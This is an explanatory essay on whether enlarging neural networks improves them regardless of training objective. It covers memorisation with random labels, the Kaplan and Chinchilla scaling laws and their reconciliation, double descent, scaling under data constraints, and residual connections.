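# Does making a neural network larger improve it whatever it is trained to do?

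## What the claim says and how it can be read

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers a little at a time until the function's outputs score well on some chosen measure. The number of parameters, written N, is what people usually mean by a network's size. Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, recalls that networks for reading handwritten digits had one or two million parameters in 2010. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion. Performance rose along with size, and the idea took hold that making a network larger improves it whatever it is trained to do. This claim is loose enough to be read in several ways, of which one is provable, one is false, and many fall in between.

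### A network with ten parameters

Münchmeyer (2024), in *Shallow Neural Network*, a university physics lecture, works through a network small enough to write out. It has one input, one output and three "hidden units" between them. Suppose its job is to predict a town's electricity demand, in megawatts, from the day's temperature x. Each hidden unit multiplies x by a weight and adds an offset. If the result is positive the unit passes it on, and if not it passes on zero. The output is a weighted sum of the three results plus one last offset. That makes ten parameters: two inside each unit, one on the way out of each, and the final offset. One possible setting is:

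demand = 30 + 2·max(0, 15 − x) + 3·max(0, x − 22) − 3·max(0, x − 35)

The town uses 30 megawatts when the temperature is between 15 and 22 degrees. Each degree below 15 adds 2 megawatts for heating, and each degree above 22 adds 3 for cooling, until use levels off at 35 because every air conditioner is already running. The graph therefore has four straight pieces and three corners. Each additional hidden unit adds three parameters and allows one more corner, so a network with D hidden units has 3D + 1 parameters.

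Training sets the network's parameters. It starts from arbitrary values and compares the network's predictions with past records. The **objective** is the quantity that training reduces, here the average squared gap between prediction and record, and the **loss** is its current value. If the network predicts 50 for a day on which the town used 52, the squared gap for that day is 4. Training repeatedly calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, then moves them all slightly. The **training loss** is the loss on the days used for training, and the **held-out loss** is the loss on days kept back.

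The grid operator wants to avoid blackouts, which neither of these quite measures. For that goal, a forecast 2 megawatts too low is much worse than one 2 megawatts too high, but the objective gives both the same penalty of 4. **Task performance** is the score on what people actually want.

**Architecture** is the arrangement of units and connections. An **inductive bias** is an assumption built into the learner that makes it favour some solutions before it receives any data. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) distinguishes hard biases from soft ones. His standard example of a hard bias is the convolutional network for images. It can be made from a network in which every unit is connected to every pixel by deleting most of the connections and forcing the rest to share weights, so that one small pattern detector slides over the whole picture. A soft bias favours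 some solutions without ruling any out. For the demand curve, a hard bias would be a limit of two corners, while a soft bias would allow a thousand but add a penalty for each, so that a corner appears only where it improves the fit to the records enough to outweigh the penalty.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Larger is better whatever the training" can mean any of these:

- A larger network reaches a lower training loss on any objective.
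- A larger network reaches a lower held-out loss.
- A larger network does better at useful tasks, whatever its training data and objective.
- Adding parameters gains more than improving the objective or the design would.

People slide between them easily, since in the best-known cases all the numbers improved together. The evidence for each is quite different.

### What extra capacity guarantees

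The claim about training loss has a short proof if "reaches" means "could reach". Adding a fourth hidden unit to the demand network, which brings it to 13 parameters, and setting the new unit's outgoing weight to zero leaves the predictions unchanged. If F is the set of functions the small network can compute and F′ is the set for the large one, then F ⊆ F′, so the minimum loss over F′ is at most the minimum over F. This is true whatever the loss measures, so "any objective" is justified here.

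The guarantee holds only if the larger network's class of functions contains the smaller one's, though, and a bigger N does not ensure that. *Residual Networks*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that a larger class may lie further from the target if it does not contain the smaller one. Two networks with different architectures can easily have classes that are not nested.

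Enough capacity can bring the training loss all the way to zero, with relatively few weights. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a network with a single hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any values on n distinct data points with d inputs each. For a year of demand records (n = 365, d = 1, no two temperatures identical), that is 731 weights. The construction sorts the days by temperature and places a corner in the fitted line just below each day's temperature. Then, from coldest to warmest, it chooses the slope after each corner so that the line hits that day's value. Each new corner leaves the fit on colder days unchanged, because its unit outputs zero there.

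All of this concerns which settings exist, but training can fail to find them. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues compared plain image networks of 20 and 56 layers. The deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and let its 36 extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but after training it had the higher training error.

A wider network also inherits the bad settings of narrower networks, along with the good ones. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a wide network inherits every critical point of every narrower one. A critical point is a setting where the loss is locally flat, so training has no direction to move in. The added weights may, however, provide a way to reduce the loss from the bad ones.

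### Lower loss on data kept back

There is no comparable proof for held-out loss. The 731-weight network that fits every recorded day exactly also fits the factory closure in March and the faulty meter in July, and its predictions between the recorded temperatures may take any value. This is overfitting, and on the older textbook view it was the expected result when a network had more parameters than data points.

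Large networks often avoid overfitting. In the same experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the networks had well over a million parameters and 50,000 training images, and the larger of two otherwise similar networks did slightly better on new images. They concluded that the standard theory could not explain this. Wilson disagrees. He points out that much simpler models can also fit pure noise and still do well on real data. An old type of bound explains this. With high probability, the error on new examples is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the compressed size of the trained network and shrinks with the number of examples. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, so a huge network gets a good guarantee if its trained weights compress into a small file and a poor one if they do not.

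On this account, a larger network generalises better only if its architecture and training lead it to simple solutions, so the improvement depends on this inductive bias as much as on size. Researchers therefore have to measure whether loss on held-out data falls as networks grow, and they have summarised such measurements in formulas known as scaling laws.

### Random labels

The unrestricted claim about useful tasks is false, as an experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and replaced every training label with a class drawn at random. They kept the networks, objective and training settings the same. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only modestly longer than with the true labels. Their accuracy on new photographs was about 10%, the same as guessing. With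 ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.20% accuracy on the randomly labelled training images and 0.11% on new ones.

The CIFAR-10 figures below come from runs without the usual methods for discouraging memorisation. The fully connected networks are larger versions of the demand network. The smaller one has 2,352 pixel values as inputs, 512 hidden units and ten outputs, so it has (2,352 × 512) + 512 + (512 × 10) + 10 = 1,209,866 parameters.

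| Network | Parameters | New images, true labels | Training images, random labels | New images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |

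With random labels, going from one hidden layer to three improved the fit to the training set and did nothing for new images.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, applied the idea to language models. They trained GPT-type models on random strings, which have no pattern to find, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the measurement on a family of much smaller models and gets about 0.8 bits per parameter. The constant therefore depends on the set-up, but in both cases storage grows roughly in proportion to N. So making a model larger does help on meaningless data, by letting it memorize more.

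A defender of scaling can fairly answer that nobody trains products on shuffled labels. The experiment doesn't refute the narrower claim that size helps when the training data and the task share some structure, but it does show that the benefit depends on that shared structure. Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels, increasing the fraction in steps. At every step the networks fitted the training set perfectly, while their error on new images climbed steadily towards 90%, so the rise could not be detected from training accuracy.

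### Size apart from data, compute and design

Part of the confusion arises because N rarely grows alone. Training on each example takes a number of arithmetic operations roughly proportional to N, so a larger network trained on the same data uses more compute. Developers usually give it more data as well. If the grid operator moves from three hidden units and one year of records to thirty units and ten years, and the forecasts improve, the extra units may not have contributed to the improvement.

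The history of language models has the same flaw as evidence. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel early in 2026, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic said that GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text and did not generalise well. He said generalisation came with GPT-2, when the training text widened to a broad scrape of the internet. But GPT-2 was also more than ten times larger, so the episode doesn't show how much each change contributed. More recently, training text has grown without a matching increase in model size. Morris and colleagues point to a leading model of 2024 that had only 8 billion parameters but was trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), nearly 2,000 per parameter.

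To test the effect of a network's size, an experimenter has to either hold the data fixed and let compute rise, or hold compute fixed and train the larger network on less data. The best size can differ between these two experiments.

The true-label column of the table allows a small test of the fourth claim, that size gains more than better design. Adding 525,312 parameters to the fully connected network gained just under 2 percentage points. Switching to the Inception design gained a further 33, with about 86,000 fewer parameters, so better design helped far more at that scale and on that task. However, a comparison at a single size, on one task with 50,000 images, cannot test the usual defence of scaling, which is about longer-term progress. According to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", general methods that exploit growing compute eventually overtake those that rely on built-in human knowledge.

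### The scaling hypothesis and what it presupposes

Branwen's statement of the case for size is the best known, and it is more careful than the slogan. He wrote it in response to GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, an ability nobody had designed into it. He uses the phrase "blessings of scale" for the pattern that learning becomes faster, better and more stable as the network, the compute, the data and the difficulty of the problem grow. The scaling hypothesis holds that this pattern is the key to general intelligence, which would then be simple units and simple learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a very large scale. In its strong form, once researchers have found an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to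 do well on all the data. In the weak form, which he ascribes to the laboratory DeepMind, researchers must first invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and each piece will then scale.

Branwen also offers a mechanism, which he illustrates with arithmetic. A large network contains a vast number of possible sub-models. Those that memorise are the quickest to learn, and at first a table of remembered sums takes less room than a general procedure for addition. But no table can hold every sum in an internet-sized body of text. With enough examples, the table takes more room than the procedure, and the simplest sub-model that still predicts the text is one that adds. This is why he says larger is better "if there is enough data & compute". Without them, a large network may only memorise sums.

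The hypothesis is about increasing size, data and compute together, on varied problems, after someone has found a suitable architecture. It does not extend to every training objective. Branwen's later and openly speculative *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* moves further from size alone. It proposes training far larger networks on small, diverse, heavily filtered datasets at very high learning rates, which means changing the weights by a large amount at each step. This would be a major change in how people train networks.

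Amodei is equally selective about what matters. He gave Patel a list of seven factors, which he says he has held to since 2017: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that "can scale to the moon", and two items concerning numerical stability. He says cleverness beyond these matters little. The list has no separate entry for parameter count.

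From an engineering point of view, the presuppositions come down to five conditions, all of which must hold at once.

1. **Objective.** Lowering it must keep forcing the network to capture more of the data. Sorting photographs into ten classes can be done with a small part of what is in them, so the pressure to learn more runs out.
2. **Data.** They must contain a great deal of structure that a network can learn, from common patterns to rare ones. A demand curve with three corners is soon exhausted, and random labels offer nothing to begin with.
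3. **Architecture.** It must be able to express that structure, and its signals must neither explode nor die away as it grows.
4. **Optimiser.** The procedure that adjusts the weights must go on making progress at the larger size. The simplest methods often do not.
5. **Infrastructure.** The hardware and software must run the training correctly. Suppose a bug lets a text predictor glimpse a trace of the word it is about to predict. A small network may never notice, while a large one learns to exploit the leak and its training is ruined.

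Defenders and critics of scaling can both accept this list. Defenders will emphasise that developers kept the conditions satisfied while networks grew many thousandfold, so that in practice increasing size became a dependable way to improve them. Critics will answer that the real achievement was satisfying the conditions, and that people have wrongly credited size for it. Appealing to conditions also risks circularity, since anyone can blame a failure of scaling on some condition that nobody checked. Testing the conditions separately from the final result avoids this problem. He and colleagues did so for the optimiser and architecture when they found that a 56-layer network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one, which indicates a training problem whatever the larger network scores on new images.

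## How error falls as parameters are added

Researchers find a scaling law by training many networks of different sizes, recording the held-out loss of each, and looking for a simple formula that fits the results closely. Most of this work concerns language models, which are trained to predict the next token in a text by assigning a probability to every possible token. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A network that always gives the right token a probability of one in seven has a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95 nats.

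### The first law for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the architecture behind the GPT models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When text was plentiful, the held-out loss followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the parameter count, leaving out the embedding tables that turn tokens into numbers. N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³, which depends on how the researchers split text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The scaling exponent is 0.076. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the doubling starts from a million parameters or from a billion. At that rate, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

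The network's proportions hardly affected the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Having too little training text raised the loss by an amount that depended on N^0.74/D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a network 8 times larger needs about 5 times as much text to avoid this increase.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute, C, between network size and training data. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per training token, and calculating the adjustments takes about four more operations, so C is about 6ND for N parameters and D tokens. They found that the best N grew as C^0.73, which leaves D to grow as C^0.27. By this result, a developer with ten times the compute should make the network 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9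 times as much text. Many of the large models that followed, from GPT-3 to the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, trained on about 300 billion tokens each.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

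E is the loss that no network can remove, because the preceding text often doesn't determine the next word, as in "she ordered a". A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

The formula gives the best split of compute between parameters and text. Since D = C/(6N), the loss for a fixed C depends only on N, and it is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss as much as 1% more text. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If the two exponents are equal, this is the square root of C, and parameters and text should grow in the same proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the power of C in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The resulting rule of thumb is about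 20 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as it had spent on Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but beat it on a large range of tasks, including by more than 7 percentage points on the MMLU exam questions. It also beat a model with 530 billion parameters. Chinchilla and Gopher used slightly different optimisers, so the comparison between them was not perfectly clean. In a smaller but cleaner test, which used equal compute and networks of similar proportions, a network with 2.80 billion parameters reached a lower loss than one with 4.74 billion. When compute is fixed, adding parameters can make a network worse, because each extra parameter uses compute that could have gone into training on more text.

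### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run for about 130 billion tokens, so when they measured the loss early in a run, the learning rate was still high.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues checked this with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the method step by step. The best network size grew as a power of C, and the table gives that exponent for one of their two datasets.

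| Method | Power of C |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small networks | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

Leaving out the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, understates compute by about 10% for the largest networks and about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues also made the warm-up, an opening stretch of training with small adjustments, equally long for all sizes, so the small networks were still in it when they should have been finishing. The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, made little difference.

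Pearce and Song (2024) offer a simpler explanation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They attribute most of the gap to Kaplan's leaving out the embedding parameters while working with small networks. One of his networks, with 2 layers and a width of 128, had about 390,000 parameters by his count, but the embedding table for 50,257 tokens adds 6.4 million. In a network of 1.5 billion parameters, the table adds only about 5%. Pearce and Song trained five tiny networks and got a power of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left the embeddings out.

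Both explanations involve the vocabulary layers, but they differ on how much warm-up and tuning mattered. Either way, part of the apparent advantage of size came from the experimental method. Porian and colleagues found that their corrections lowered the loss a lot in small training runs but very little in large ones, so poor training of the small networks had exaggerated the advantage of size.

### What ten times the parameters would gain

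The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the size term A/N^α is about 406.4/4,870 = 0.083 and the data term B/D^β is about 410.7/2,520 = 0.163. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.94. With ten times the parameters and the same text, the size term falls to 0.038 and the predicted loss to 1.89. With unlimited parameters, the predicted loss would be 1.85.

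These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had added to the error. The published constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The new fit, with E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, is consistent with a ratio of 20.

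| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| 70 billion | Unlimited | 1.77 | 1.90 |

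The three rows below Chinchilla all use ten times its compute. Adding text helps clearly more than adding parameters under the published constants, but only about as much under the refit. Under both, ten times the parameters lowers the loss by 0.045. With the published constants, that raises the typical probability of the right token from about 1 in 6.9 to 1 in 6.6.

A defender of scaling would compare this reduction only with the part of the loss above the floor, because nobody can remove the floor. The reduction then looks larger, since ten times the parameters removes 18% of that part using the published constants and 29% using the refit. How much this matters for useful tasks is a separate question.

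### How much weight the formula can bear

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is fairly robust. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, refitted the law with each version, and got about 20 every time. Adding a constant to every count had a larger effect. It gave values of α between 0.20 and 0.48 and made the best ratio change with compute, much as the missing embeddings had done to Kaplan's result. The rule also depends on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which better data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter.

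The "unlimited" rows are less certain because Chinchilla's formula adds a size term and a data term, which assumes that the two effects are independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured the loss over two large grids of network and dataset sizes and found that the effects interact. Increasing both sizes together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains combined. The additive formula is accurate in the middle of the grids but several percent off in the corners, where a network is very large or very small for its data. An error of 2% at a loss of 1.9 is nearly 0.04, about as much as the gain from ten times the parameters. Videau and colleagues propose raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power. Their formula still leaves a loss that no number of parameters can remove while the data stay fixed, so only the limit's exact value is in doubt.

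Extrapolating to much larger runs is harder still. A fitting program returns a single set of constants, though others may match the data just as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published collections of training runs and searched for every fit at least as good as the one the standard method returned. They then used these fits to predict losses at 300 times the largest compute in each collection. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of this spread arose because the standard method fit the data imperfectly. But on an artificial dataset, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

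### Images, video and mathematics

The same kind of law also holds for data other than English text. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, 2020) turned images, video, image-caption pairs and mathematics problems into sequences, and trained Transformers to predict the next element. In all four cases the loss followed a power law plus a constant. The best model size for a given amount of compute, C, also followed a power law, with nearly the same exponent for every kind of data. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise found that the best size grew as C^0.50 on a second collection of web text and C^0.53 on computer code.

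This near-universal exponent describes how to divide compute between size and data. It does not mean that loss falls equally fast everywhere. Exponents for the loss itself are comparable only between fits of the same form. Chinchilla's 0.34 is more than four times Kaplan's 0.076, though both describe English text, mainly because Kaplan's formula has no floor. In Chinchilla's law, with unlimited text, going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the loss from 2.46 to 2.04. In a formula without a floor, the same improvement corresponds to an exponent of 0.08.

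Henighan and colleagues varied the data but trained every network on the same objective, predicting the next element of a sequence. Their result is therefore much better evidence that larger networks do better on any kind of data than that they do better on any objective. In one experiment they did change the objective, by training the image models further to classify photographs. The classification error kept falling smoothly with size, even where the original loss had levelled off, but those networks had already learned a great deal from the first objective.

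### What the added parameters do

There are several accounts of why loss falls as a power of size, and they probably describe different parts of the same process.

One explanation for this fall in error is geometric. A Transformer of width m represents text as a list of m numbers. Each feature of the text, such as being in French or being inside a quotation, corresponds to a direction in this m-dimensional space. At most m directions can all be at right angles to one another. A language model must represent many more features than that, so their directions overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others. For two directions chosen at random, the average squared overlap is exactly 1/m, so doubling the width halves this interference. Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that the interference produces a part of the loss proportional to 1/m. The layers reduce error mainly by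 averaging, much as a group's average guess is more accurate than a single guess. This gives a second part of the loss, which is inversely proportional to depth.

These give a prediction about N. A Transformer has about 12 × depth × width² parameters, so if depth and width grow together, N grows as the cube of the width. A loss proportional to 1/m is then proportional to N^(−1/3), and this exponent of 0.33 is close to the 0.34 and 0.35 of the two Chinchilla fits. The match is encouraging but not conclusive, because other mechanisms can give a similar exponent.

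In another account, the scaling exponent is a property of the text. Some patterns in text are very common, but most are rare. Suppose the k-th most common pattern appears with frequency proportional to 1/k^1.34, and a network with N parameters learns the most common patterns first, using a fixed number of parameters for each. The patterns it has no room for then contribute a loss proportional to N^−0.34, so ten times the parameters cuts this loss to 46% of its previous value. If frequency were proportional to 1/k², the same increase would cut it to 10%.

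Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, solved a related case exactly. Their model predicts each token from the one before it, using a layer of limited width to represent the vocabulary. Token frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the k-th most common word is proportional to a power of 1/k. The excess loss depends on the width, the vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent, and in a certain range it follows the familiar power law. The predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text. A model that looks only one token back is much simpler than GPT-3, but the result shows that limited width and uneven token frequencies are enough to produce a scaling law.

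The simplest explanation for the fall in error is that larger networks can store more. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters could hold about 250 billion bits. Its loss of 1.94 nats per token equals 2.8 bits, so recording all 1.4 trillion training tokens would take about 3.9 trillion bits, even using the network's own predictions to compress them. The network has room for roughly 6% of that, so it can lower its loss across the whole text only by finding regularities, and a larger network has room for more of them.

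Some of these accounts depend more on the training than others. The storage account requires almost no assumptions, since a network can store even random strings, but for the same reason it implies only a lower training loss. The geometry of overlapping directions is also the same for any data, though the data and the objective determine how many features are worth representing. The frequency account depends entirely on the data.

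### Overfitting and double descent

Chinchilla's law assumes that a network trains on each piece of text once. When data are scarce, developers train on the same text repeatedly, and a network that is large relative to its data can start to overfit.

In 2000 Rich Caruana, Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles reported early evidence against the traditional advice to use a smaller network. They found that networks with far more hidden units than they needed could still predict new cases well, provided that training stopped once held-out error began to rise. Large and small networks seemed to learn the parts of a task in a similar order, so stopping a large network's training in time left it resembling a well-fitted small one.

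Later work found that held-out error can fall again even when training is not stopped early. As parameters increase, held-out error first falls, then climbs to a peak near the size at which the network can only just fit every training example, and then falls a second time. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. At the peak, essentially only one curve passes through all the points, and it has to swing wildly to reach any faulty ones. A larger network can fit the same points with many different curves, and ordinary training tends to find a smoother one. Wilson does not consider double descent mysterious, since much simpler models show it too. The second fall again depends on inductive bias as well as size.

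### Larger networks on a fixed supply of text

Language models now face this problem because compute is growing faster than the supply of good text. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes over the same data. They could describe the damage by adding one term to Chinchilla's formula. In its simplest version the term is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of extra passes, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of distinct tokens. Overfitting gets worse with more parameters, more repetition and less text. In the fuller versions, the damage grows more than in proportion to N/U.

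The best response was often a larger network trained for fewer passes. For 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of compute, Chinchilla's formula, which treats repeated text as new, gives an optimum of 700 million parameters and 10 passes, while the new formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both networks, and the larger one had the lower loss (2.88 nats against 3.02).

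Stronger weight decay also reduced the overfitting term by about 70%. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if training repeatedly increases it. That happens for patterns found in thousands of documents but mostly not for the peculiarities of a single document.

For the main test in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained networks of up to about 400 million parameters on only 100 million tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest network could store the whole text about three times over. With fixed settings, the loss fell to a minimum of 3.35 nats at 10¹⁹ operations, then rose as they used more compute. They then made two changes.

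- **Weight decay that grows with the network.** They measured the best setting at 110 combinations of size, data and passes, and found that it rises as N^0.40 and as the number of passes to the power 0.66. A network ten times larger needs about 2.5 times the weight decay.
- **Ensembling.** They trained several networks separately, from different random starting points, and averaged their predictions. Each network overfits in its own way, so the errors partly cancel. The gain grows roughly as 1 − 1/M, where M is the number of networks: two give about half of the possible benefit and four give about three quarters.

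With both changes, the loss was 3.27 at 10¹⁹ operations and below 3.20 at 10²⁰, and it was still falling. The larger budget was 12 times larger than any used to fit the formula, so this was a real test of its predictions.

When a single network was enlarged on fixed data, better weight decay delayed the point at which the loss began to rise but did not prevent it. In the full recipe, which also used ensembling, the best size for each network and the best number of passes grew at first and then levelled off, and further compute went into adding more networks. Ten networks of 400 million parameters have the same total as one network of 4 billion, but enlarging a single network speeds up overfitting, while adding another to the ensemble usually reduces it. Total parameters could therefore usefully keep growing, but only if they were spread across an ensemble.

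In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, members of the same group (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) have since applied the formula to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, partly motivated by a comparison with the human brain. At that scale, the formula's best total parameter count, summed over the whole ensemble, is about 7,000 times Chinchilla's. This extrapolates to 12,500 times as much data as the largest dataset behind the formula, which had 400 million tokens, and to a billion times as much compute as the tests used. The equally good fits that Mlodozeniec and Frei compared already gave very different predictions at 300 times the compute.

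In fields where each measurement is expensive, developers may do better to look for related data. *PerturbDiff* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts how a cell's gene activity changes after a drug, a signalling protein or a genetic edit. Measuring a cell destroys it, so nobody can observe the same cell before and after, and there are far more combinations of cell type, drug and dose than anyone can test. Measurements of untreated cells are much more plentiful, so the researchers trained their network on those first and then on treated cells. When treated cells were scarce, this consistently worked better than training on treated cells alone.

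## Architecture, built-in assumptions and trainability

Scaling laws describe networks that train successfully. Until about 2015, large networks often trained poorly, and adding units or layers improved accuracy little or even reduced it.

### Large networks that trained badly

Dauphin and Bengio (2013), in *Big Neural Networks Waste Capacity*, trained networks with a single hidden layer to sort 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They described each photograph by its content of 1,000 standard visual patterns, and they varied the number of hidden units from 1,000 to 15,000. Each extra unit adds about 2,000 weights and should remove at least one training error, because it could memorise one photograph that the network gets wrong. Beyond 5,000 units, however, the networks removed fewer than one error per added unit in 300 passes through the data. Error did not rise with size,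 but the training curves of all the networks above 5,000 units converged towards the same point.

Dauphin and Bengio suspected that gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training procedure, was at fault. Their evidence is inconclusive because they tried only two learning rates, and the best rate depends on a network's width.

Extra depth did more harm in the plain networks that Kaiming He and colleagues tested. Their 56-layer network had a higher training error than their 20-layer one. On ImageNet, a 34-layer network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training, and its error on new images was also higher, at 28.54% against 27.94%. Training for three times as long did not remove the problem. On the smaller CIFAR-10 photographs, a 110-layer network got more than 60% wrong.

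### How researchers removed the obstacle

**Keeping signals the right size.** Each layer multiplies the size of the signals passing through it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, the signal shrinks to 0.3% of its original size after 56 layers, and if it is 1.1, the signal grows about 200-fold. The same happens to the corrections that travel backwards through the network during training. Careful initialisation sets the factor close to 1 at the start. A unit with m inputs adds up m random terms, and the typical size of that sum grows as √m, so the starting weights should shrink as 1/√m.

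Training then changes the weights, so the factor drifts. Normalisation continually corrects this drift by subtracting the average from a set of values and dividing by their spread. The values 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 200, 400 and 600. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, does this for each unit across a batch of training examples. Transformers usually normalise across the units for a single token instead.

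**Residual connections.** The plain networks in the experiments by He and colleagues already had batch normalisation, and the backward signals in them were a healthy size. The researchers suspected instead that training struggles to make the extra layers pass their input through unchanged. They changed each block of layers from y = F(x) to

y = x + F(x)

where x is the block's input and F is what its layers compute. With every weight in F at zero, the block now copies its input exactly, so training only has to learn what to add to it. The backward corrections also gain a direct route, because any change in x changes y by the same amount, plus whatever F contributes.

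The addition needs no parameters, so each pair in this table has the same number of weights.

| Error on new images | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| ImageNet, 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | over 60% | 6.61% (mean of five runs) |

The change sped up training of the 18-layer network but made almost no difference to its accuracy. The 110-layer network worked only with the change.

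Residual connections may reduce, but not eliminate, the difficulty of training deeper networks. In *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), which used simplified networks, going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 in plain networks and 1.5 in residual ones. The deepest plain network also needed a learning rate ten times lower, which may explain some of that gap. Residual connections also do not prevent overfitting. When He and colleagues trained a residual network with 1,202 layers and 19.4 million parameters, its training error fell below 0.1%, but its error on new images was 7.93%, higher than that of their 110-layer network with 1.7 million parameters.

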